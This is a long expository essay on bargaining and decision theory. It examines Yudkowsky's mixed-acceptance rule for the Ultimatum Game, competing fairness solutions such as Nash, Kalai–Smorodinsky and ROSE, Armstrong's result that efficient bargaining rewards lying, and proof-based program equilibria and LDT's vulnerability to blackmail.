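### Does anyone gain by misstating a fair share?

Yudkowsky says that players can't do better by estimating their own fair share as higher or lower than others do. Whether this is true depends on the other player. The table shows the average payoff of a Responder who follows the mixed-acceptance rule with different claims, against three Proposers who know its policy. The first insists on $5 each even when the Responder would take less. The second uses the matching policy to keep the Responder from averaging more than $5, but takes advantage of lower claims. The third has no idea of fairness and makes whatever offer earns her the most.

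| Responder's claim | Insists on $5 each | Limits the Responder to $5 but exploits low claims | Maximises her own take |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $5 | $4 | $4 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | just under $4 | just under $5 | $6 |
| $8 | just under $2 | just under $5 | $8 |

Understating its share never helps the Responder, and loses it money against any Proposer willing to exploit this. Overstating loses money against the first Proposer, who keeps offering $5 even though the Responder often rejects it, and gains nothing against the second. It is very profitable against the third, the CDT Proposer who gives $9 to a Responder that demands it. The claim about overstating therefore holds only if the other player has its own idea of fairness and is willing to lose money to defend it.

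Even then, the Responder does best to claim what the Proposer thinks it deserves, whether or not it agrees. If she thinks it deserves $4, it gets just under $4 on average by claiming $5, and $4 for certain by claiming $4. Claiming $4 also raises her take from about $5 to $6. In a single game against this Proposer, giving in would cost the Responder nothing.

But a Responder that always adopted the Proposer's view would be easy to exploit, since Proposers would have reason to believe, or pretend to believe, that the Responder deserves $1. So Yudkowsky says that players shouldn't adjust their lists of acceptable outcomes to each opponent in a way that rewards skewed claims. His argument that players don't benefit from overstating their claims applies to an opponent whose strategy stays fixed.

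The players could do better by changing their views together. If the Proposer's claim drops from $6 to $5.50 and the Responder's from $5 to $4.50, the claims add up to $10 and each player gets 50 cents more. Armstrong noted that they could negotiate such a change, but that they could also use blackmail in the negotiation.

The claim also depends on the Proposer making only one offer. Suppose the Responder accepts a $1 offer half the time and, after rejecting it, will consider only a fair one. A comment on Samin's post shows that the Proposer can exploit this by offering $1 first and then, if the Responder rejects it, $5. She averages $7 and the Responder $3. The comment suggests that the Responder reject every opening offer, explain its policy, and use the probabilities only for an offer it knows to be final. Another commenter objected that people often have good reasons to come back with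 a better offer, such as finding that their alternative was worse than they thought. A Responder that can't tell these people from exploiters must either miss some good trades or risk being cheated.

Other trading partners cause a similar problem. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer who offers an unfairly low price gets only half the paperclips she wanted, but this is no penalty if she can buy the other half next door at the same price. Likewise, a Proposer who could take her $10 to a new Responder after each rejection would keep offering $1 until someone accepted, and end up with $9. The chance of rejection deters her only if it lowers the total she can expect from all her options.

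The rule works best when players already have similar ideas of fairness, and Soto sees no convincing reason to expect this even of very intelligent agents. Updateless agents that start with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies. Greater intelligence helps agents coordinate, but it also helps each of them find ways to get a little more for itself. Soto compares the problem to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves.

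Some researchers look for methods that don't require players to agree about fairness. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) studies changes to all players' strategies that leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. For example, two sides that would have gone to war could instead agree to honour the result of a simulated war. In the meeting example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, the assistants could agree to use the third slot whenever they would otherwise have picked different slots, so each person gets 1 instead of 0.

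DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if players' beliefs meet certain conditions, each player will prefer a program that guarantees them at least their lowest payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing. In the meeting example this minimum is 1. But when two players divide $10, giving all of it to one of them wastes nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

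## What determines the fair split?

The mixed-acceptance rule doesn't determine what split is fair. If the Responder thinks the Proposer should keep F dollars, the limit on the probability of accepting a lower offer changes from 5/s to F/s. The table applies this limit to three views of the Responder's fair share.

| Responder's fair share | Accepts $1 | Accepts $2 | Accepts $4 | Proposer's best offer |
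|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 78% | 88% | 100% | $3 |
| $5 | 56% | 63% | 83% | $5 |
| $8 | 22% | 25% | 33% | $8 |

The formula works equally well in each row, so it doesn't favour $5. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky openly assumed a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and hoped that learning how to use one would suggest what that definition should be. The formal version in *Cooperative Oracles* also starts by giving each player a set of outcomes that it considers fair.

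### Comparing two people's gains

One natural answer is that both players should gain equally. It is easy to check that two amounts of money are equal, but a dollar may matter much more to one player than to the other, so it might seem better to equalise their gains in utility.

Utilities have no common scale. A utility function describes one person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, and multiplying it by any positive number leaves those preferences unchanged. If we count one unit of utility per dollar for each player, equal gains in utility means $5 each. If we count ten units per dollar for the Responder instead, it will make the same choices as before, but equal gains now means $9.09 for the Proposer and 91 cents for the Responder.

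Myerson (1977) proved in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* that any solution meeting four conditions must equalise the players' gains on some scales of utility. But two strangers can know that such scales exist without knowing which ones to use. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that people manage to compare utilities because they are similar enough to imagine themselves in each other's place, or because they use dollars as a substitute for utility. Bargaining theorists have often avoided such comparisons by looking for solutions that stay the same when either player's utility is rescaled.

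### Four ways to divide $10

The simplest candidate is equal money, which gives each player $5 whatever their utilities are.

The Shapley value divides a joint gain according to what each player adds. If the players join a project in random order, each player's share is the average amount by which the total rises when they join. In the Ultimatum Game, neither player can get anything alone, so whoever joins second adds the whole $10. Each player is second half the time, so each player's share is $5. This calculation uses only dollar amounts, so it ignores any difference in how much the players value the money.

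Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) proposes a solution that does take utility into account, by choosing the split that maximises the product of the two players' gains in utility over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying one player's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best split stays the same. With linear utilities the product is s · (10 − s), which is largest at s = 5.

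The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient split at which both players get the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. With linear utilities, this means s/10 = (10 − s)/10, which again gives $5 each.

Now suppose the Responder is risk-averse and its utility is the square root of its money, while the Proposer's is still linear. The Nash solution maximises

s · √(10 − s)

which is largest when s = 2(10 − s), or about $6.67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires

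s/10 = √((10 − s)/10)

which gives s ≈ 6.18. Both players then get about 62% of their maximum utility.

| Solution | Responder's share, linear utility | Responder's share, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Shapley value | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Nash | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $5.00 | $3.82 |

Both solutions that use utility give the risk-averse player less. This makes sense as a prediction, because someone who dreads leaving with nothing will settle for less, but it is harder to defend as fair. A Responder might have square-root utility because it is poor and the first few dollars matter most, and many people would see that as a reason to give it more.

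The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ because they rest on different conditions. Nash's solution must not change when the players lose options they would not have chosen. Suppose both utilities are linear and a rule caps the Responder's share at $5. The Nash solution is still $5 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the Responder gets only $3.33, because the Responder's maximum falls to $5 while the Proposer's stays at $10. One can argue that losing good options should weaken the Responder's claim, or that options nobody would have chosen should not matter.

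### What it costs to use different solutions

Two sincere players may therefore disagree about the fair point even if they know each other's preferences exactly. The next table shows how much they lose when the Responder has square-root utility and follows the simple version of the mixed-acceptance rule. In the fourth column, the Proposer always offers what she thinks is fair. In the last column, she uses the matching policy from the previous section, conceding just often enough to keep the Responder's average utility at the level she thinks is fair.

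| Proposer uses | Responder uses | Responder accepts her fair offer | Average loss if she always makes it | Average loss with matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Equal money | 75% | $2.50 | $1.18 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal money | 81% | $1.91 | $0.82 |
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 93% | $0.73 | $0.36 |

If the Proposer believes in equal money and the Responder in the Nash solution, no money is lost, because the Proposer offers $5 and the Responder would have been content with $3.33. But people tend to find the principle that favours them more convincing, so the combinations in the table are more likely.

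Society might settle on whichever solution is easiest to maintain. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies this by supposing that people can impose outcomes that break a social norm, but only at a cost. The norm that is easiest to maintain can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about those costs.

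### Should threats change the split?

The Nash solution measures each player's gain relative to what she would get without a deal, so a player can improve her share by making failure worse for the other. Suppose the Proposer has a button that destroys $4 of the Responder's own money, and she will press it if there is no deal. With linear utilities, the product of their gains becomes s · (14 − s), which is largest at s = 7, so the Proposer gets $2 more than she would without the button, and she never has to press it.

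Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the same problem in the CoCo value, a solution for games in which players can pay each other. If one player invents an option that she doesn't care about and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value awards her $500. Players who used it would have a reason to keep inventing worse ways to hurt each other.

In 2022 Diffractor, who writes under that pseudonym, proposed the ROSE value as a replacement. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". A coin decides which player leads. The leader chooses an act and pays the follower just enough to reply in the way that makes their total payoff as large as possible. For each act, the leader can extract the highest total that the follower's replies allow, minus the most the follower could get for itself. Let E₁ and E₂ be the most that players 1 and 2 can extract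 when they lead, and T the highest total in the whole game. A player who follows gets what remains of T, so on average player 1 gets

T/2 + (E₁ − E₂)/2

The ROSE value resists threats in the sense that a button that only destroys the follower's money doesn't help the leader. Pressing it lowers the total and the follower's best payoff by the same amount, so the leader can extract no more than before.

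A critic of the proposal objected that it would leave an honest baker unable to make a living. In the critic's example, a baker named Bob has already made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Giving it to her costs him nothing, so the ROSE value is for her to pay a cent. One answer is that Bob should phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and she knows she will want the bread, she would commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she could commit to paying $2.02 if she does. Even then, Bob makes only a cent of profit on average, even if the bread is worth $5 to Alice.

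A Responder that can only accept or refuse is in the same position as Bob with his finished bread. Suppose offers run from $1 to $9. If the Proposer leads, she offers $1 and extracts $9. If the Responder leads, the best it can do is commit to accepting any offer. The Proposer could then still get $9 by offering $1, so the Responder can extract only $1. The formula gives the Proposer 5 + (9 − 1)/2, or $9, and the Responder $1, the same split as backward induction.

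The result changes if the Responder can choose a policy. It can then commit first to rejecting any offer below $9, which leaves the Proposer with at most $1. Both players can now extract $9, so the ROSE value is $5 each.

The Responder's policy of rejecting low offers is a threat, since rejection hurts both players and the policy is meant to change what the Proposer does. It can raise the Responder's share because the ROSE value resists only threats to destroy money unconditionally, not threats to destroy it if the other player is greedy. A commenter on Diffractor's earlier post argued that updateless agents can choose any policy, so a theory of bargaining should not exclude always driving straight in Chicken. By the same reasoning, the Responder may choose to reject low offers. But this argument doesn't distinguish a fair refusal from extortion, and the difference seems to depend on what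 each player deserved before the bargaining began.

### Focal points and symmetry

Schelling offered a way to choose between solutions without proving that one is right. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had made no plan. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station is a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to choose it.

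Yudkowsky gives fairness a similar status. Even if no principle of decision theory singles out $5, an agent does well to treat it as fair when other agents do.

The best argument that the players will agree on a fair split is symmetry. With linear utilities, swapping the players' names doesn't change the set of possible payoffs. Someone who looks only at those payoffs and concludes that one player should get $6 has just as much reason to give $6 to the other. An even split is the only efficient split that avoids this problem, and two strangers can each work that out alone. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Shapley solutions all require symmetry, which is why they agree in the linear case.

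Some evidence suggests that people are drawn to the middle. In the classroom experiments described earlier, acceptance jumped at exactly half. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 12 Bargaining* summarises field studies, including some of eBay negotiations, that found more offers to "split the difference" than theory would suggest. However, the midpoint between two offers need not split the gain evenly. In the used-car example, a seller who asks for $7,500 and a buyer who bids $5,500 would meet at $6,500, which gives each of them $1,500. If the seller had opened at $7,900, they would have met at $6,700, and she would have gained $200 more.

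Symmetry is also less helpful when players can describe the situation in different ways. Suppose the $10 comes from a job on which the Proposer worked three hours and the Responder two, and the Responder also spent $2 of its own money on materials. Dividing the money equally gives them $5 each, equal pay per hour gives the Proposer $6 and the Responder $4, and equal profit after expenses gives the Proposer $4 and the Responder $6. Each division treats the players equally in some respect. If each player chooses the division that gives it $6, they claim $12 in total, and under the policies in the previous section they lose $2 on average.

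Bargainers may even disagree about who the players are. Suppose it takes a factory owner and at least one of two workers to produce $10. If all three bargain separately, the Shapley value gives the owner $6.67 and each worker $1.67. If the workers form a union and bargain as one player, the owner gets $5 and the workers share the other $5, even though nobody's contribution has changed.

The Ultimatum Game isn't perfectly symmetric either, because one player makes the offer and the other replies. A Proposer could argue that this role entitles her to more. An even split is focal only if both players consider the difference in roles irrelevant.

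The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both give splits that don't depend on the scale of each player's utility. This counts against a commenter's claim on Yudkowsky's 2013 post that the Nash solution must be the focal point for all agents because it was the only reasonable method with this property. Agents who settle on $5 by symmetry when both have linear utility may still be unable to choose between the Nash split of $3.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of $3.82 when one of them is risk-averse.

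### Why an efficient solution rewards lying

So far the players have known each other's preferences. If they have to state them, each may be able to get a better deal by lying. Armstrong, in *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, considers procedures that take two players' stated utilities for a set of outcomes and return an outcome or a lottery over outcomes. He proves that no such procedure can meet all three of these conditions in every case:

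- Pareto optimality, which means that no available outcome or lottery would be better for one player without being worse for the other, according to the stated utilities.
- Symmetry, which means that if the stated utilities are perfectly symmetric, both players get the same utility.
- No reward for lying, which means that a player never gains by misstating its utilities when the other player is honest.

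The proof uses two situations with five outcomes each. In each pair of numbers, player X's utility comes first and player Y's second.

| Outcome | True utilities, situation 1 | True utilities, situation 2 | Stated utilities after the lie, both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
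| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If both players are honest in situation 1, Pareto optimality and symmetry require outcome B, which gives each of them 0.95. If Y lies and says that B is worth only 0.4 to him, the efficient results under the stated utilities in the last column are A, B, C, lotteries between A and B, and lotteries between B and C. Any chance of A would reward Y's lie by raising his true average above 0.95. To avoid rewarding the lie, the procedure must return B, C or a lottery between the two.

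In situation 2, if both players are honest, the procedure returns E, which gives each of them 0.55. If X instead overstates what B and D are worth to her, the stated utilities are identical to those after Y's lie in situation 1, so the procedure must again return B, C or a lottery between them. These give X a true utility of at least 0.6, which is more than she gets by being honest. So one of the two lies must benefit the player who tells it. Economists already had related results, and a commenter pointed to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

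The proof shows only that lying helps the liar in at least one case. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any definite outcome that both players prefer to no deal. For example, a Proposer could claim that keeping less than $8 would be far worse for her than walking away. If the Responder believes her and applies the Nash solution, she keeps $8. If both players lie in this way, they will usually end up with no deal.

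Players can remove the incentive to misstate their preferences by giving up Pareto optimality and tossing a coin to decide who chooses the outcome. But this can be very wasteful. In situation 1, the winner would choose A or C, so each player would average 0.5, when both could have had 0.95. An inefficient solution doesn't necessarily remove the incentive, either. Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* points out that under any bargaining solution, efficient or not, a liar can get any outcome that some honest player in the same position could have obtained. The only solutions he found that remove the incentive to lie are variations on the coin toss.

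Yudkowsky devised the mixed-acceptance rule in response to Armstrong's proof, treating a false claim about fairness as equivalent to a false claim about utility. Always splitting the difference between the players' claims would be efficient, but it would reward exaggeration. If the Responder thinks $5 each is fair, a Proposer who claims $6 would get $5.50, gaining 50 cents. The mixed-acceptance rule removes that gain, but it causes some deals to fail.

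The rule doesn't solve the problem Armstrong's proof is about, because a Proposer can still lie about her attitude to risk. If a Proposer with linear utility convinces the Responder that her utility is the square root of her money, a $1 offer can earn her $6.71 on average instead of $5.

The proof also covers bargaining in general, where people may value the same outcomes very differently. When two players who are not risk-seeking have only a sum of money to divide, an even split meets all three of Armstrong's conditions because it is efficient, symmetric, and independent of what they say about their preferences. The players then need to waste money only if they disagree about whether an even split is fair.

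## Can the mixed-acceptance rule be derived from a formal decision theory?

Yudkowsky reached the mixed-acceptance rule informally, by asking what a sensible agent would want to avoid. A formal derivation would start from LDT's formula and a description of the two players, and show that the formula selects the rule. According to Arbital, LDT has no proven unique solution to the Ultimatum Game.

The triangle in the formula marks the supposition that the agent's algorithm Q outputs a policy π. To use the formula, an agent must work out what else would be true on that supposition, and this is where the difficulty begins. In simple cases, researchers can either change a node in a causal graph or add the supposition to a set of axioms as an extra premise.

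### Changing a node in a graph

A causal graph has a node for each relevant fact and arrows from causes to effects. A CDT agent changes the node for its own act and follows the arrows forward. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version in which the graph also has a node for the output of the agent's algorithm, with arrows to every place where someone runs or predicts that algorithm. The agent sets this node to each policy in turn, follows the arrows to find the policy's expected payoff, and picks the policy with the highest expected payoff.

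In a graph of the Ultimatum Game, arrows run from the Responder's policy to both the Proposer's prediction and the Responder's reply. Setting the policy to "reject everything below $9" changes the prediction, so a Proposer who only wants money offers $9.

Adding chance to the graph brings it closer to the mixed-acceptance rule. Suppose that in one game out of ten the Proposer presses the wrong button and offers $4, whatever she has predicted. A Responder that rejects everything below $9 averages $8.10, because it turns down the mistaken offers. But it could accept $4 just under one time in six without giving her a reason to offer $4 on purpose, since she keeps $6 when a $4 offer is accepted and $1 when a $9 offer is accepted. This raises its average to about $8.17. The best policy therefore has the same shape as the mixed-acceptance rule, but its fair point is $9 rather than $5, because this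 Proposer will meet any demand that leaves her a dollar.

This calculation was easy because the graph was already drawn. Soares and Fallenstein point out that no one has a general method for drawing such graphs from a detailed description of the world. Such a method would have to recognise every copy of the agent's algorithm, even one written in another programming language, and every imperfect model of the algorithm. According to Arbital, it is doubtful that these graphs can represent anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places.

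Another problem arises when both players use LDT. The Proposer's policy depends on her prediction of the Responder's policy, and the Responder's policy depends on its prediction of hers, so the arrows in the graph form a loop. Pearl's method for changing a node requires a graph without loops.

### Searching for proofs

The other method treats the whole situation, including the Proposer, as a program E that computes the outcome. Nobody has to draw any arrows, because whatever depends on the agent's algorithm does so through the code. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o it tries every policy π, looking for a proof of

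Q = π → E = o

where the arrow means "implies". The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

Yudkowsky describes this search for a Responder facing a Proposer who simulates it. The Responder first looks for a policy that provably yields $10 and finds none, because the Proposer never offers $10. It then looks for one that yields $9 and tries "reject everything below $9". Assuming it follows this policy, it can prove from the Proposer's code that she offers $9 and that it accepts, so the search stops.

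The mixed-acceptance rule with a fair point of $5 would earn the Responder $5 from this Proposer. The search would have to fail at $9, $8, $7 and $6 before it reached any policy worth $5.

It would fail at those amounts against a Proposer who used the matching policy described earlier, which keeps any Responder from averaging more than $5. The table compares the Responder's average payoffs against the two Proposers, assuming both take advantage of a Responder who accepts everything.

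| Responder's policy | Proposer who maximises her own take | Proposer who limits the Responder to $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything below $9 | $9 | just under $5 |
| Reject everything below $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Mixed acceptance, fair point $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Accept everything | $1 | $1 |

Even if the search could handle averages, it would find a tie at $5 in the last column and adopt whichever policy is listed first. Mixed acceptance beats a threshold only when a Proposer makes a low offer anyway, and neither Proposer in the table ever does.

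To prefer the mixed-acceptance rule, the agent would have to weigh mistakes and honest disagreements by their probabilities. But the proof search works only when a policy provably leads to a definite outcome. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version that maximises expected utility instead, and find that it would need probabilities conditional on the algorithm producing an output that it does not produce. That event has probability zero, so ordinary probabilities conditional on it are undefined.

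### Programs that read each other's code

Both methods take the Proposer's program as given. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which both players choose programs, and each program receives the other's source code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The standard example is CliqueBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate. If one player submitted a different program, the other's CliqueBot would defect, so neither has a reason to switch.

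The same approach works in the Ultimatum Game. Suppose both players submit the same program, which has instructions for each role. If the other player's program is identical, it offers $3 as Proposer and accepts as Responder. Otherwise, it offers $1 as Proposer and rejects everything as Responder. A Responder who submitted a different program would get at most $1, and a Proposer who submitted one would get nothing. The programs would be just as stable with $5 or $7 in place of $3.

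Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, known as a folk theorem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state that, with some restrictions on the programs, players can achieve a set of average payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies produces it, with each player randomising independently. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the most it can get when the other player tries to minimise its payoff.

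With offers from $1 to $9, a hostile Responder can keep the Proposer from getting anything by rejecting every offer, and a hostile Proposer can limit the Responder to $1 by never offering more. Every split from $1 to $9 therefore meets the conditions. Some wasteful outcomes also meet them. If the Proposer always offers $5 and the Responder accepts 40% of the time, each averages $2, and some pair of programs makes that an equilibrium.

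Two versions of CliqueBot that differ by a single character will defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoid this problem with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. By this theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both FairBots find the proof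 and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

Bargainers could use the same argument. Suppose the Proposer's program offers $3 if it can prove that the Responder's program accepts $3, and the Responder's program accepts $3 if it can prove that the Proposer's program offers it. By Löb's theorem, they agree on $3. If both programs were written for $7 instead, they would agree on $7. Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems, noting that programs like theirs turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but give no way to resolve them.

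Simulation doesn't narrow the choice much either. One program that Cooper and colleagues discuss cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. Two such programs may simulate each other in a chain, but the chain ends once one of them cooperates outright. Cooper and colleagues extend this idea and prove that programs with a shared source of random numbers can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, but the limits they find are unrelated to fairness.

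A derivation also can't show that the mixed-acceptance rule is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues observe that no program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except the given one. Likewise, a Proposer could offer $9 to every Responder except those who use mixed acceptance. Any proof in favour of the rule therefore has to specify which opponents it covers.

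Randomness is a further problem. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that this game has no Nash equilibrium when the players choose among proof-based programs, even if they randomize their choice. For any finite set of programs on one side, some program on the other side beats them all.

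Arbital mentions a more successful treatment of chance, in which two agents maximise expected utility while modelling each other and reach a Nash equilibrium. The agents use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and answers randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. But every offer from $1 to $9 belongs to some Nash equilibrium of the Ultimatum Game, so this result doesn't select $5 or the mixed-acceptance rule.

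### An opponent who accepts only surrender

The LDT formula can also concede far too much. The Proposer from earlier offers $1 to a Responder who accepts everything and nothing to any other. Against her, the proof search finds no proof that any policy earns more than $1, then finds a proof that accepting everything earns $1. The formula therefore selects that policy over the mixed-acceptance rule, which would have earned nothing from her.

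Arbital shows that this can get much worse in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where either player can also press a button that costs each of them $100. Suppose an LDT agent moves second against a CDT agent. It adopts the policy of defecting if the CDT agent cooperates and pressing the button otherwise. The CDT agent foresees this and cooperates, so the LDT agent gets $3 and the CDT agent gets nothing.

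A cleverer opponent works out which policy the LDT agent will choose, and presses the button unless that policy is to cooperate unconditionally. Every other policy would cost the LDT agent $100, so it cooperates and gets nothing, while its opponent can defect and take the $3.

The formula goes wrong because it treats the opponent's program as a fixed part of the environment, which leaves out the possibility that she is making the threat only because she expects it to work. Arbital concludes that the formula as written doesn't fully capture LDT's principle. An agent should refuse such threats, or at least refuse them often enough that the opponent gains nothing by making them. The mixed-acceptance rule does this in the Ultimatum Game, but only because Yudkowsky designed it to. Deriving a general "no-blackmail equilibrium" remains an open problem.

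### When better prediction makes an agent worse off

A stronger reasoner can lose to a weaker one even without a threat. Soares and Fallenstein describe Vladimir Slepnev's game, in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, while the human knows only that the agent is very good at predicting people.

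The human reasons that the agent will foresee any number she writes and adapt to it, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best reply, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein call the result uncomfortable because the agent's greater predictive power has harmed it.

The problem is known as "agent simulates predictor", after a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is powerful enough to work out the predictor's answer. The discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* explains the failure in terms of proofs. The agent can prove that taking one box would pay nothing, but it can't prove that it would pay $1,000,000. This asymmetry is worrying because it steers the agent away from taking one box. One possible defence is that the agent's axioms don't guarantee the predictor's reasoning is consistent, and an agent with that doubt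 may be right to take both boxes.

A Proposer could exploit a Responder in the same way. She writes a program that offers $1 to everyone, trusting the Responder to read it. The Responder's proof search finds that no policy earns more than $1, so the Responder adopts one that accepts. Mixed acceptance would earn only 55 cents on average. To resist, the Responder would have to let its policy influence what she writes, but by the time it runs the search, her program is already part of E.

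### Garrabrant's fair sets

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Scott Garrabrant assumed that each player already has an idea of fairness, rather than deriving one, and asked whether the players can always find an outcome that all of them accept.

An outcome is a list of possibly randomized strategies, one for each player. Each player has a fair set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. Garrabrant requires every fair set to come from a rule that takes in everyone's strategies and returns the strategies that player could use without being exploited. The fair set consists of the outcomes in which the player's own strategy is one that the rule returns. The rule must always return at least one strategy, and it must also return every random mixture of the strategies it returns. It must also be continuous in the sense that the limit of any sequence of outcomes in the fair set is also in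 the fair set.

The proof combines all the players' rules into a single map, which assigns a set of outcomes to each outcome. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used in a standard proof that Nash equilibria exist, implies that some outcome belongs to the set the map assigns to it. Each player's strategy in that outcome is acceptable to that player, so the outcome lies in every fair set. The outcomes that lie in every fair set form a closed and bounded set, so at least one is Pareto optimal among them. The players adopt such an outcome, choosing arbitrarily if there are several.

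One of his examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two demanding players. If the first cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the payoffs that fit his numbers are 2q − p for the first player and 2p − q for the second. Full cooperation gives each of them 1. But each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Neither will let the other have more than 0.8, and each lowers this limit by 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each of them the same payoff u, where

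u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), which gives u = 23/30, or about 0.77

Because of their demands, each gets 0.23 less than under full cooperation. Most of this loss comes from the disagreement itself, since without the penalty each would still get only 0.8.

Garrabrant's argument also covers the earlier disagreement, in which the Proposer thinks the Responder deserves $4 and the Responder thinks each player deserves $5. Suppose the Responder's fair set contains every outcome in which the Proposer averages at most $5, and the Proposer's fair set contains every outcome in which the Responder averages at most $4. Both sets meet the conditions. The best outcomes they share give the Proposer $5 and the Responder $4, the same averages that the mixed-acceptance rule and the Proposer's matching policy produced.

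But the players can reach those averages without the rule. Suppose the Proposer offers $5 half the time and $4 half the time, while the Responder always accepts $4 but accepts $5 only 80% of the time. The Proposer then averages $5 and the Responder $4. If the Proposer could react to the Responder's policy, she would offer $4 every time and keep $6, so the policy would be foolish. Garrabrant's procedure still allows it, because the players settle on a complete outcome together and neither reacts afterward. The procedure therefore yields the right payoffs in this case but doesn't determine the acceptance probabilities.

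It also assumes that players have access to each other's strategies, as they would with something like a reflective oracle, and it puts few limits on what they may consider fair. In another of Garrabrant's examples, one player refuses to get less than the other, while the second considers an outcome fair whenever he himself cooperates. The acceptable outcomes range from both players getting 1 to the first getting 2 and the second getting −1. All of them are Pareto optimal, so the choice among them is arbitrary. An always-accepter in the Ultimatum Game would also make the choice arbitrary, since it considers no offer fairer than another.

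### Supposing the impossible

Many philosophers doubt that LDT's suppositions make sense. If the Responder's algorithm in fact outputs "accept everything", then the statement that it outputs "reject everything below $9" is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. Wolfgang Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there are no good models for supposing something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a false mathematical statement. By that standard, if the algorithm had rejected $1, the Responder would have got $9 and would also have got nothing.

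Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would probably become incoherent, because an agent who supposes something that arithmetic refutes, while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, breaks the ordinary rules of probability. He also asks what the agent may hold fixed, for example whether a Responder who supposes that its algorithm rejects $1 in this game must also suppose that the algorithm gives different answers to other problems.

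Contradictions can cause practical problems for the proof search. Soares and Fallenstein consider using the search to find the best policy for a program that can only do one thing. If a Responder's entire program is "accept everything", Peano arithmetic proves that it never outputs "reject everything below $5". Every statement that begins "if it output that policy" is then provable, including the statement that it would get $10. The search may therefore recommend rejecting everything below $5.

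The problem goes away when the search is choosing its own policy. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the search will not choose π. The search could then prove that π leads to the best possible outcome, so it would choose π, contradicting the first proof. If arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the search picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. Soares and Fallenstein still doubt that implication is the right way to understand what would happen if an agent chose differently.

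MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that without an account of these suppositions the theory is only a "promissory note". He also questions whether there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different algorithms if it has its usual meaning. Nothing inside the calculator determines what the sign means, so on his view nothing determines whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm either.

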